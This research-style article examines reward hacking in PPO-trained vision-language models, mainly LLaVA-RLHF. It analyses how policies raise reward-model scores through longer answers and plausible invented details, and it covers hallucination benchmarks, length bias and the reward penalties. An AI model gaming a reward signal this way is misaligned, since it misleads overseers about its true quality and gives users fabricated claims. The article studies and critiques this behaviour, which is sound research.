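# Reward hacking in vision-language models trained with PPO

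## How PPO trains a vision-language model, and how hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes an answer. These models describe photographs, read signs and count objects. They also hallucinate, meaning they state things that the image does not support, such as that there is a fork beside a plate when the picture shows no fork.

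One way to reduce such mistakes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method adapted from text-only language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick. The vision-language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The classic version uses an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this last step. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model to go through the whole process.

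PPO training is vulnerable to reward hacking because the reward model only estimates human preference. The vision-language model can sometimes raise its score by writing longer, more elaborate answers that are no more faithful to the image.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

LLaVA, the open model on which LLaVA-RLHF builds, combines an existing image encoder with an existing language model. The encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, a linear layer maps those vectors into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model reads the image and question as one sequence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples that each contain an image, a question and a finished answer. It adjusts the model's weights to make each next token of the answer (a word or a fragment of one) more probable. The result is called the SFT model.

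At this stage the model learns by imitating demonstrations, so it copies their errors too. A text-only GPT-4 wrote the original LLaVA demonstrations from captions and object locations, and Sun and colleagues note that some misdescribe the image. They also suspect that the model learns to confidently describe details it cannot see, because whoever writes a demonstration does not know what the model can make out in the image.

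For the reward model, annotators look at an image, a question and two answers sampled from the SFT model, and choose the better one. The reward model in LLaVA-RLHF has the same architecture as the base model, except that its last layer produces a single number for the whole answer. Write $r_\theta(I,x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ about image $I$, with $y^+$ the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ the other. Training minimizes

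$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,x,y^+) - r_\theta(I,x,y^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when they differ by one point, 88 percent for two points, and 95 percent for three. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged, so a reward of 4 does not indicate whether an answer is free of hallucination.

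The label also doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. If the annotator chose an answer because it was accurate, and it was also longer, accuracy and length explain the choice equally well, so the loss does not favor either explanation.

### What PPO does

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model in training the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. For each image and question in a pool of prompts the policy writes an answer of its own, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No human looks at these answers. The objective is

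$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x),\; y\sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(I,x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid I,x)} \,\right],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the frozen starting model. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, hence the name KL penalty for the second term. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give the usual reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

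LLaVA-RLHF used $\beta = 0.1$ for the penalty. If the policy has become 10,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the penalty is 0.92 points of reward, because the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2. In a 100-token answer, making each token about 10 percent more probable is enough to produce that shift. The shift increases the net reward if the reward model scores the new answer more than 0.92 points above the old one, which corresponds to winning about 72 percent of comparisons.

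The reward arrives once, after the last token, and does not show which tokens were responsible for it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, which takes the image, the question and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of a token is the reward the answer later received minus the value model's prediction at that point. If the prediction was 1.0 and the answer received 1.6, the advantage is +0.6 and PPO makes the token more probable. A negative advantage makes it less probable. In LLaVA-RLHF the value model starts from the weights of the reward model, so it presumably starts with the same weaknesses.

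PPO also limits each update. It compares a token's new probability with its probability under the policy that wrote the current batch of answers, and once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further out doesn't improve the objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that this limit is relative to a recent policy, whereas the KL penalty pulls toward the starting one. After hundreds of small permitted steps (LLaVA-RLHF took about 500), a policy can end up far from where it began.

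One score per answer is a coarse signal for hallucination. If an answer with nine true sentences and one invented sentence scores higher than predicted, PPO tends to reinforce the invented sentence along with the true ones.

### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises without the improvement its designers wanted it to track. Some stricter definitions also require true quality to fall. The looser definition fits vision-language models better, because a policy that writes answers twice as long but no more accurate already fails to do what the designers wanted. Over-optimization is the part of a training run where further gains in reward make true quality worse.

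To observe over-optimization one needs a measure of true quality, and human labels in the necessary number are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. A reward model of 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 90,000 went into training smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters). They then optimized text-only policies against the proxies, with PPO and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under PPO followed

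$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). The curve rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

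Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than the proxy, because some of the selection would favor noise. The errors must therefore have some structure that optimization can exploit.

The KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with and without the penalty reached about the same gold score, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. A larger limitation is that the gold score, their ground truth, also comes from a reward model. If that model gave higher scores to long answers, the experiment would count length as quality.

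The pattern has held up in text. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), fitted the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. A correction for length did not cure the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as

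$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

with $M$ the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more optimization buys nothing and risks harm. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and with noise-free labels the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance. For the smallest proxies plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the square root is less secure than the general flatness of the curve. That flatness is discouraging for anyone hoping to collect a way out: going from 10,000 comparisons, the number behind LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 12 percent. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, without any PPO run, human labels or images.

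### Length as the easy target

In text-only models, the most common way for a policy to raise its score is to write longer answers. Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 outputs of an SFT model with an ordinary reward model and found that longer answers scored higher. They call the correlation strong, though the coefficients they report on evaluation data range only from about 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the model. Even so, one of their PPO policies wrote answers about a third longer than its SFT model did. A policy trained with a reward model whose length bias they had partly removed wrote answers only 14 percent longer, and human raters gave it a 57 percent win rate against the ordinary PPO policy.

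They also ran a summarization task with and without the KL penalty. Summaries averaged a length of 51 with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58 to 42. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding. If the penalty acts like early stopping, a run with neither will move further from the starting model.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain comes from longer answers. They grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each bin to isolate the improvement among answers of similar length. Then they ran PPO again, replacing the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length.

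| Preference data | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT model, learned reward | Win rate over SFT model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long-form questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates come from language models acting as judges, which may themselves favor length, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steers the policy toward descriptive text and away from padding, so some of the extra length carries content.

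Removing length from the reward was difficult. Penalizing long answers kept PPO from improving the reward at all on two of the three datasets. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preference pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to chance. On that dataset, the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. Similar biases appear in preference data for images.

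*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) surveys the work since then and proposes a common explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human judgment of an answer has many dimensions, and a reward model compresses them into one number, so answers of very different quality can receive the same score. Optimization then favors whichever of those answers is easiest to produce. The survey sorts the resulting hacks by what they exploit: surface features such as length, shortcuts that skip the real work, the evaluator's weaknesses, or the test environment. In this scheme, verbosity exploits a surface feature, and a vision-language model that fills in likely details from its knowledge of language instead of using the image is taking a shortcut. A single long answer can involve both hacks.

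The survey is useful mainly as an overview of the field. It reports no new experiment that would distinguish compression from rival explanations, and its description of over-optimization as "a structural guarantee" is stronger than the fitted curves of Gao and colleagues can support.

### How hallucination is measured

A hallucination rate can be measured per claim or per response. The claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are false, or of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim.

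CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) has a version of each. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) for images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, matches them to COCO's categories and checks them against the objects known to be in the picture:

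$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

If a caption names a table, a plate, a cup, a chair and a fork, but the picture has no fork, one of the five objects is absent and the caption scores 0.2 at object level. At sentence level it counts as a failure, just as it would if all five objects were invented. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) explains that the object-level score for a whole test set pools the mentions from all captions. This gives long captions more weight.

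Caption length affects the object-level and sentence-level rates differently. If each object a model names has an independent 5 percent chance of being absent from the image, the object-level rate is 5 percent at any length, but the sentence-level rate is 23 percent for captions that name five objects and 64 percent for those that name twenty. This matters more now than it did in 2018 because current practice is to ask for a detailed description and allow up to 512 tokens, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), so the "sentence" being scored is a whole answer. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same limit on 500 randomly chosen COCO images.

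A model can also improve its CHAIR score by saying less, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside it, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. CHAIR scores depend on which objects are recorded as present in each image. Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object labels with human-written captions to make this record, because using either source alone counted correct mentions as hallucinations. CHAIR doesn't detect wrong colors, counts or positions, or objects outside its category list.

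POPE, by Li and colleagues, uses yes/no questions about whether a given object is in the image instead of descriptions. Half the questions concern absent objects, chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from objects that often occur together with what the picture shows ("adversarial"). The usual summary is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the answer "yes". This score should be read alongside the share of "yes" answers. Sun and colleagues list a result for an early LLaVA that answered "yes" 99 percent of the time, was right on about half the questions and still had an F1 of 66. POPE tests whether a model recognizes objects when asked about them, so it shows little about what the model invents in a long description.

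Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination in open-ended answers. It has 96 questions, each about a different image, in eight types that include counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. They chose questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. The judge is a text-only GPT-4, which is given a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. For answers from two models, its verdicts on whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human verdicts 94 percent of the time.

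The judge rates each answer from 0 to 6. Answers without hallucination get 3 to 6, from uninformative (3) to very informative with good analysis (6). Answers with hallucination get 0 to 2, also in order of informativeness. The benchmark gives an average score and a hallucination rate, which is the share of answers rated below 3. The average can change while the hallucination rate stays the same. For example, if two of four answers contain hallucinations and all four are uninformative, the ratings are 0, 0, 3 and 3, so the average is 1.5 and the hallucination rate is 50 percent. If all four were instead as informative as the scale allows, the ratings would be 2, 2, 6 and 6, which raises the average to 4 and leaves the rate at 50 percent.

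The judge is also instructed to count extra detail in an answer's favor as long as none of it is false. One worked example in the instructions is a long answer about a smokestack, full of general remarks on air pollution and climate change. By contrast, a model that always gave an uninformative but harmless reply would average 3, more than any model Sun and colleagues tested. With only 96 questions, one answer moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, and a rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about five points.

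LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality in conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. GPT-4 rates the model's answer and a reference answer written by a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference's. A score of 100 means the ratings are equal, and higher scores are possible. The benchmark doesn't count hallucinations separately, so a fluent answer with an invented detail can still score well. Because short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues recommend running the two benchmarks together.

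## LLaVA-RLHF with a plain reward model: longer answers, no fewer hallucinations

The released LLaVA-RLHF models were trained against a reward model that receives written captions of the image along with the answer. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained policies against a plain reward model, which receives only the image, question and answer. Those policies scored higher than the SFT model on LLaVA-Bench but no higher on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, saying that the policies learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The scores fit that explanation, but they published no answer lengths to confirm it.

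### The training run

Sun and colleagues started from LLaVA-SFT+, a version of LLaVA with better training data. They fine-tuned it on 98,000 LLaVA conversations and three sets built from human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k. They held back another 60,000 LLaVA conversations, using 10,000 to collect preferences and 50,000 as prompts for PPO.

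Twenty-eight crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of answers and were told to choose the one with fewer hallucinations or, if the two tied on that, the more helpful one. A single reward model learned both criteria from the same 10,000 labels. Two of the worked examples given to the workers suggest how other preferences could enter the labels. In one, about a sleeping cat, the first answer is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but the only error described in the explanation is in that answer. This may be a misprint. In the other, both answers give accurate advice to a beginner skier, and the longer one is labeled more helpful.

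In the version of their paper published in 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Sun and colleagues added figures on label quality. Labelers agreed with each other 69 percent of the time, and the reward model matched their choices on 65 percent of 500 held-out pairs. Sun and colleagues describe 65 as near 69, but a reward model could score higher than 69. If every labeler independently picks the better answer with the same probability, 69 percent agreement implies that each is right about 81 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then match about 81 percent of the labels, well above the reward model's 65. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues also attribute the paired answers to the base 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, whereas in the main text they attribute them to "our SFT model". If the appendix is right, the reward model was trained on answers from a weaker model than the one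 it later scored.

The PPO prompts came from the 50,000 LLaVA conversations, 12,000 A-OKVQA questions and 10,000 VQA-v2 questions. Only the first question of each conversation was used, because prompts from later turns would include GPT-4's earlier answers, which may contain hallucinations. Training went through these prompts four times in about 500 steps of 512 answers each. The reward model therefore scored roughly 250,000 answers, or 25 for every human comparison used to train it.

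### Why the reward model misses the policy's errors

Sun and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from the SFT model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each. When the two models are the same size, they therefore share nearly all their weights, including those that convert the image into input for the language model.

Suppose the SFT model tends to mistake a napkin beside a plate for a fork. The policy then writes that there is a fork, and the reward model scores the sentence as consistent with the image because it uses much the same internal representation of that image. The reward model is therefore least likely to catch the mistakes the policy is most likely to make. Preference training can correct some of them, since a labeler who sees the napkin will mark the answer down. But 10,000 comparisons cover few of the possible confusions, and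 each label applies to a whole answer, so it does not identify the fork as the error.

Sun and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers, which they attribute to the SFT model's poor alignment of image and text. When the reward model can't distinguish a true sentence from a hallucinated one, its score depends on other differences between the answers, such as length, fluency or the amount of explanation.

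Captions help because they provide evidence that does not pass through the image encoder. Sun and colleagues call the augmented version Fact-RLHF. Its reward model reads five human-written COCO captions, or three written rationales for an A-OKVQA question, before it scores the answer. In their diagram, the policy calls a sign unclear and guesses American fast food, while the captions mention Javier's Tacos and Mexican food. The reward model can find this contradiction by comparing two pieces of text, but it cannot do the same for details that the captions leave out.

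### One reward for true and invented sentences

Even when the reward model notices an invention, PPO still has to spread its one score over all the tokens. LLaVA-RLHF does this with generalized advantage estimation. Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$, which is zero before the last token if one ignores the KL penalty, and let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction just before that token. The advantage is

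$$A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t .$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of rewards that arrive later. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the estimate relies on the reward that actually arrived, as opposed to the value model's predictions along the way. Sun and colleagues set both to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, which leaves the simple form of the advantage described earlier,

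$$A_t = R - V_t ,$$

with $R$ the reward for the complete answer, the same for every token.

An example in which each sentence is a single step shows the effect of $\lambda$. The value model predicts a reward of 1.0 before the policy writes an invented sentence and 0.7 after it, and the finished answer receives a reward of 1.6 because the rest of it is good. With $\lambda = 1$, the invented sentence has an advantage of $1.6 - 1.0 = +0.6$, so PPO makes it more probable, whereas with $\lambda = 0$ its advantage would be $0.7 - 1.0 = -0.3$ and PPO would make it less probable.

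Setting $\lambda = 1$ can still work if the reward model penalizes the invented sentence. Over many samples, answers with that sentence will score lower on average than answers without it, and the policy will eventually learn to leave it out. But the training signal is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of other sentences that influence the score. A smaller $\lambda$ would rely more on the value model, which starts from the reward model's weights. If neither model scores an answer lower for the invented sentence, no setting of $\lambda$ will discourage it.

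*RLHF-V* (2024), which presents a rival method, makes the related criticism that ranking whole answers can give credit to features that merely correlate with the preferred answers, which usually leads to reward hacking. In its method, annotators correct the hallucinated segments, so the training signal shows where the error is.

### What the ablation shows

Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, comparing versions of their system that differed in one or more components. They used 7-billion-parameter (7B) policies and tested them on LLaVA-Bench, MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench. MMBench tests perception and reasoning with multiple-choice questions.

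| Training of the 7B model | Reward model | MMBench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original LLaVA data | none | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| SFT, original data, then PPO | 7B, plain | 40.0 | 78.2 | 85.4 | 1.4 |
| SFT, enlarged data | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| SFT, enlarged data, then PPO | 7B, plain | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| SFT, enlarged data, then PPO | 13B, plain | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
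| SFT, enlarged data, then PPO (Fact-RLHF) | 13B, with captions | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

With the enlarged data, PPO added 1.5 points on LLaVA-Bench using a 7B reward model and 7.1 points using a 13B one. The MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8 in both runs, while MMBench fell from 52.1 to 50.8 with the 7B reward model and to 48.9 with the 13B. The stronger plain reward model thus greatly improved the policy's scores from a judge of general answer quality, but brought no measurable gain in faithfulness and some loss of multiple-choice accuracy. The 13B reward model also takes images at a higher resolution than the 7B one (336 pixels a side against 256), so lower resolution can't fully explain why the 7B model failed to reduce hallucination.

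Fact-RLHF raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1 and recovered most of the loss on MMBench. On LLaVA-Bench it scored only 0.7 points higher than RLHF with the plain 13B reward model.

The pattern is milder in the two runs on the original LLaVA data, where plain PPO improved all four scores a little. The model had more room to improve there. The trade-off between judged quality and multiple-choice accuracy appears only in the runs that started from the better SFT model.

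Several of these differences are small relative to the noise. The ACL version lists MMBench at 1,031 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The drop to 50.8 could easily be chance, though the drop to 48.9 is less likely to be. The MMHal-Bench scores are even less reliable. The original 7B LLaVA scores 1.3 in the ablation but 1.55 in the paper's detailed results, so a gain of 0.3 from Fact-RLHF is weak evidence of progress. Each row appears to come from a single training run, and the paper gives no error bars.

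The POPE result also complicates the case for Fact-RLHF, whose F1 is 1.2 points lower than the SFT model's. The correct answer to half of the POPE questions is "yes", but the share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1 percent for the SFT model to 41.8 percent for the Fact-RLHF policy, while average accuracy stayed at about 83 percent. F1 fell because the policy had become more reluctant to confirm objects without getting better at recognizing them.

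Sun and colleagues report hallucination rates for the SFT and Fact-RLHF models but not for the plain runs. "No fewer hallucinations" is therefore an inference from the average MMHal-Bench score, which also depends on how informative the answers are. If the plain policies did write longer answers, the flat score is slightly odd. Either the added text didn't count as informative, or more answers contained hallucinations, which offset the gain in informativeness, or the answers to these questions were hardly longer. The plain runs' hallucination rates would help to distinguish these explanations.

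The ACL version repeats the ablation unchanged. LLaVA-RLHF reaches 96 percent of GPT-4's level on LLaVA-Bench in its abstract, compared with 94 percent in the 2023 abstract, because the newer figure is for the 13B model and the older one is for the 7B model. Both versions list 95.6 for the 13B Fact-RLHF model and 94.1 for the 7B one. The ACL introduction still has 94, and the project page by Sun and colleagues gives both 95.6 and 96.6 for the 13B model. None of these figures is for a model trained with a plain reward model.

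### Did the policies gain by writing more?

Sun and colleagues attribute the plain runs' results to the policy's tendency to "manipulate the naive RLHF reward model by producing lengthier responses". They also report that models trained with RLHF are often more verbose, and that the extra text tends to bring more hallucinations. One could check this explanation with the average answer length of each model in the ablation and curves of reward and length over the 500 steps. Neither version of the paper includes these, nor do the project page or the README of the *LLaVA-RLHF* code repository.

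The released weights listed on Hugging Face include no policy trained with the plain reward model, which is the case that needs explaining. The repository *LLaVA-RLHF-13b-v1.5-336*, from the account zhiqings, contains the 13B SFT model, an adapter for the reward model and two adapters for the policy, one of them labeled as checkpoint 250. Anyone could use these to measure how much longer the answers became in the final system.

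Indirect evidence makes the explanation plausible. LLaVA-RLHF follows the PPO implementation of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for training text-only models from preferences. Those models also often gave much longer answers after training. People preferred the longer answers, but hallucinations persisted, and it was unclear whether faithfulness had improved.

Vision-language models tend to hallucinate more in longer answers. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the hallucination ratio rose from 33.1 to 37.0 when the maximum answer length was raised from 128 to 1,024. In a manual check of answers at the highest limit, the hallucinations were concentrated toward the end, after a concise and more accurate opening. The effect is modest for an eightfold increase in the limit, though many answers may have ended well before reaching it.

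Length alone doesn't determine the hallucination rate, however. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) also found more hallucination in longer outputs, but a LLaVA-NeXT model trained on its own self-reflection hallucinated less at 80 percent of the maximum length than the base model did at 40 percent, while covering a comparable amount of the image content. So even if the policies trained with the plain reward model in the ablation wrote more, the added length alone wouldn't explain why they didn't become more faithful. The reward model must also have failed to favor accurate long answers over inaccurate ones.

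Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of length in text-only models by comparing answers of similar length and by training with a reward for length alone. The same two methods would properly test whether longer answers explain the 7.1-point gain on LLaVA-Bench. The case for length would be strong if the gain vanished among answers of similar length, or if a reward for length alone reproduced it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews this line of work and notes that all of the evidence comes from text chat. It says that no one had yet tested whether length inflates the measured quality of vision-language models in the same way. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the wider subject underexplored.

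### Captions and penalties changed together

In addition to captions, Fact-RLHF includes a correctness penalty, based on the known answers to the yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and a length penalty that discourages long answers to most types of question. Sun and colleagues describe both penalties in their account of Fact-RLHF, which suggests that the plain runs had neither. But neither the ablation, which lists only the method, model sizes and SFT data, nor the appendix, which gives the penalty settings, shows which runs used the penalties.

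If the plain runs had no penalties, the last two rows of the table differ in at least three ways, and any of them could explain the gain from 1.8 to 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. The recovery on MMBench would also have an obvious alternative explanation, because a reward for picking the right option trains the model for multiple-choice tests. If the plain runs did have the penalties, the comparison isolates the effect of the captions. But then the policies grew verbose despite a penalty on length, and the length explanation needs more support.

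Sun and colleagues do not report runs with only the captions or only the penalties, which would have separated the effects of the two.

### Two sample answers

Sun and colleagues open the paper with two answers from LLaVA-RLHF, one chosen as an example of greater helpfulness and the other of less hallucination. Both come from the final model, whose training included captions and penalties. They show what kinds of text the final reward still allowed, but they can't show how the policies trained with the plain reward model wrote.

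The first question asks where a photo was taken. According to the human-written reference, a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas" implies an airport in Houston. LLaVA-SFT+ correctly answers in eight words that it is the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF's answer is 59 words long. The second question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but according to the reference, nobody is riding it. LLaVA-SFT+ answers in 11 words that the rider is a man. LLaVA-RLHF declines to name a gender in an 82-word answer.

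The table below sorts the claims in the two long answers using the references. For the airport question, it also uses the list of image contents given with that question in the MMHal-Bench judge's instructions.

| Claim by LLaVA-RLHF | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The place is Houston, Texas | Visible | The sign names the city |
| There are several people, handbags and suitcases | Visible | The list includes people, luggage and bags |
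| The setting is an airport | Inferred | The reference draws the same conclusion |
| It is the baggage claim area | Inferred | Luggage makes this possible, but the reference doesn't confirm it |
| It is the lobby | Invented | No support, and it sits badly with "baggage claim" |
| It is George Bush Intercontinental Airport | Invented | Houston has more than one airport, and the quoted sign names none |
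| The sign gives the airport's name | Invented | The quoted text gives only the city |
| People and luggage support the airport setting | Generic | True of almost any airport photo |
| A motorcycle is parked at the roadside | Visible | Fits the reference, which doesn't mention the road |
| Someone is riding the motorcycle (presupposed) | Invented | The reference contradicts it |
| The rider's gender is not apparent | Inferred | True only because there is no rider |
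| The rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary | Generic | Would fit any unseen person |
| Assumptions about gender can be inaccurate and harmful | Generic | Advice unrelated to this image |

The longer answer to the airport question is less accurate. It presents George Bush Intercontinental as the name written on the sign, so a reader who can't see the photo would take it as fact. The name is only a guess, though a reasonable one, since George Bush Intercontinental is the larger of Houston's two main airports. LLaVA-SFT+ had already given everything the reference supports.

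LLaVA-RLHF's motorcycle answer improves on the SFT model's, which makes a false claim about a person who isn't there. The LLaVA-RLHF answer describes the motorcycle as parked but still refers to "the rider" and never states that there is none. Its last two sentences contain more than half of its words and would fit almost any question about the gender of someone out of view. A strict grader would count the presupposed rider as a hallucination, while a lenient one would treat the answer as a careful refusal.

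*RLHF-V* (2023), the preprint of the rival method, describes LLaVA-RLHF's style similarly. It finds the model far more engaging on short questions, but with "lengthy extensions" that can be less reasonable or relevant. On questions that need long answers, it finds that the model often describes objects that aren't there. These are qualitative remarks from a competing project, and they too concern the final model.

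The airport answer also shows how such claims can get past a text-only judge. It places the scene in a baggage claim area. The MMHal-Bench instructions include an example answer to the same question that places the scene at a terminal entrance, and the judge is told to treat that answer as free of hallucination. The two locations can hardly both be right, but the judge has only a list of people, clothing, luggage and a building, plus a reference that names the city, so it has no basis for rejecting either.

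## The length and correctness penalties in LLaVA-RLHF

In Fact-RLHF, the reward model's score is only part of what PPO maximizes. Sun and colleagues add a length penalty, a correctness penalty and a penalty for unfinished answers, all of which follow fixed rules. The names of the first two are partly misleading, because the correctness penalty rewards right answers and the length penalty rewards extra words on one type of question.

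### The full reward

The paper's appendix lists the coefficients but gives no equation. If the terms simply add up, the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ about image $I$ is

$$R(I,x,y) = r_\theta(I,c,x,y) \;+\; a(x)\,\frac{|y|}{896} \;+\; 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct option}] \;-\; 8\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{incomplete}].$$

Here $c$ stands for the captions or rationales that the reward model reads, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and 896 is the maximum length. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $a(x)$ is −10 for general questions, −40 for requests for a detailed description and +2.5 for complex reasoning questions. PPO then subtracts the KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.1.

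A correct answer to a question with a known option earns 2, and a wrong or irrelevant one earns 0. Subtracting two points for wrong answers instead would make little difference to PPO, which depends on the gap between the rewards for possible answers to the same question. A constant added to all of those rewards cancels once the value model has learned to expect it. The sign of the length coefficient does matter, because it determines whether writing more raises or lowers the policy's reward.

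Direct addition is an assumption, since the paper doesn't say whether the code rescales any term first. The code is public, in the RLHF directory of the LLaVA-RLHF repository. According to the paper, training normalizes the advantages across each batch, but this scales the combined signal as a whole, so it doesn't change the trade-off between length and the reward model's score.

### What an extra sentence costs

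Suppose the policy could stop after one sentence or add a second one of 25 tokens. The second sentence uses 25/896, or 2.8 percent, of the maximum length. Since the reward model's scores translate into preference probabilities, we can calculate how high the probability for the longer answer must be for the gain in score to exceed the added length penalty. The table excludes the KL penalty and assumes that both answers are complete and equally correct.

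| Question type | Effect of 25 extra tokens | Preference needed to break even | Effect of 100 extra tokens | Preference needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | −0.28 | 57% | −1.12 | 75% |
| Detailed description | −1.12 | 75% | −4.46 | 99% |
| Complex reasoning | +0.07 | 48% | +0.28 | 43% |

In a detailed description, adding a second sentence lowers the policy's total reward by more than a point if the reward model scores the longer and shorter answers equally (a 50 percent preference). The sentence raises the total only if the reward model's preference for the longer answer exceeds about 75 percent. On a reasoning question, an added sentence can raise the total even if the reward model scores the longer answer slightly lower.

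The length penalty on general questions is small enough to allow much longer answers. The 59-word answer about the Houston airport has 51 more words than the SFT model's. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the extra length would lower the reward by 0.74 points. To offset that, the reward model would need to give the long answer only a 68 percent probability of being preferred to the short one.

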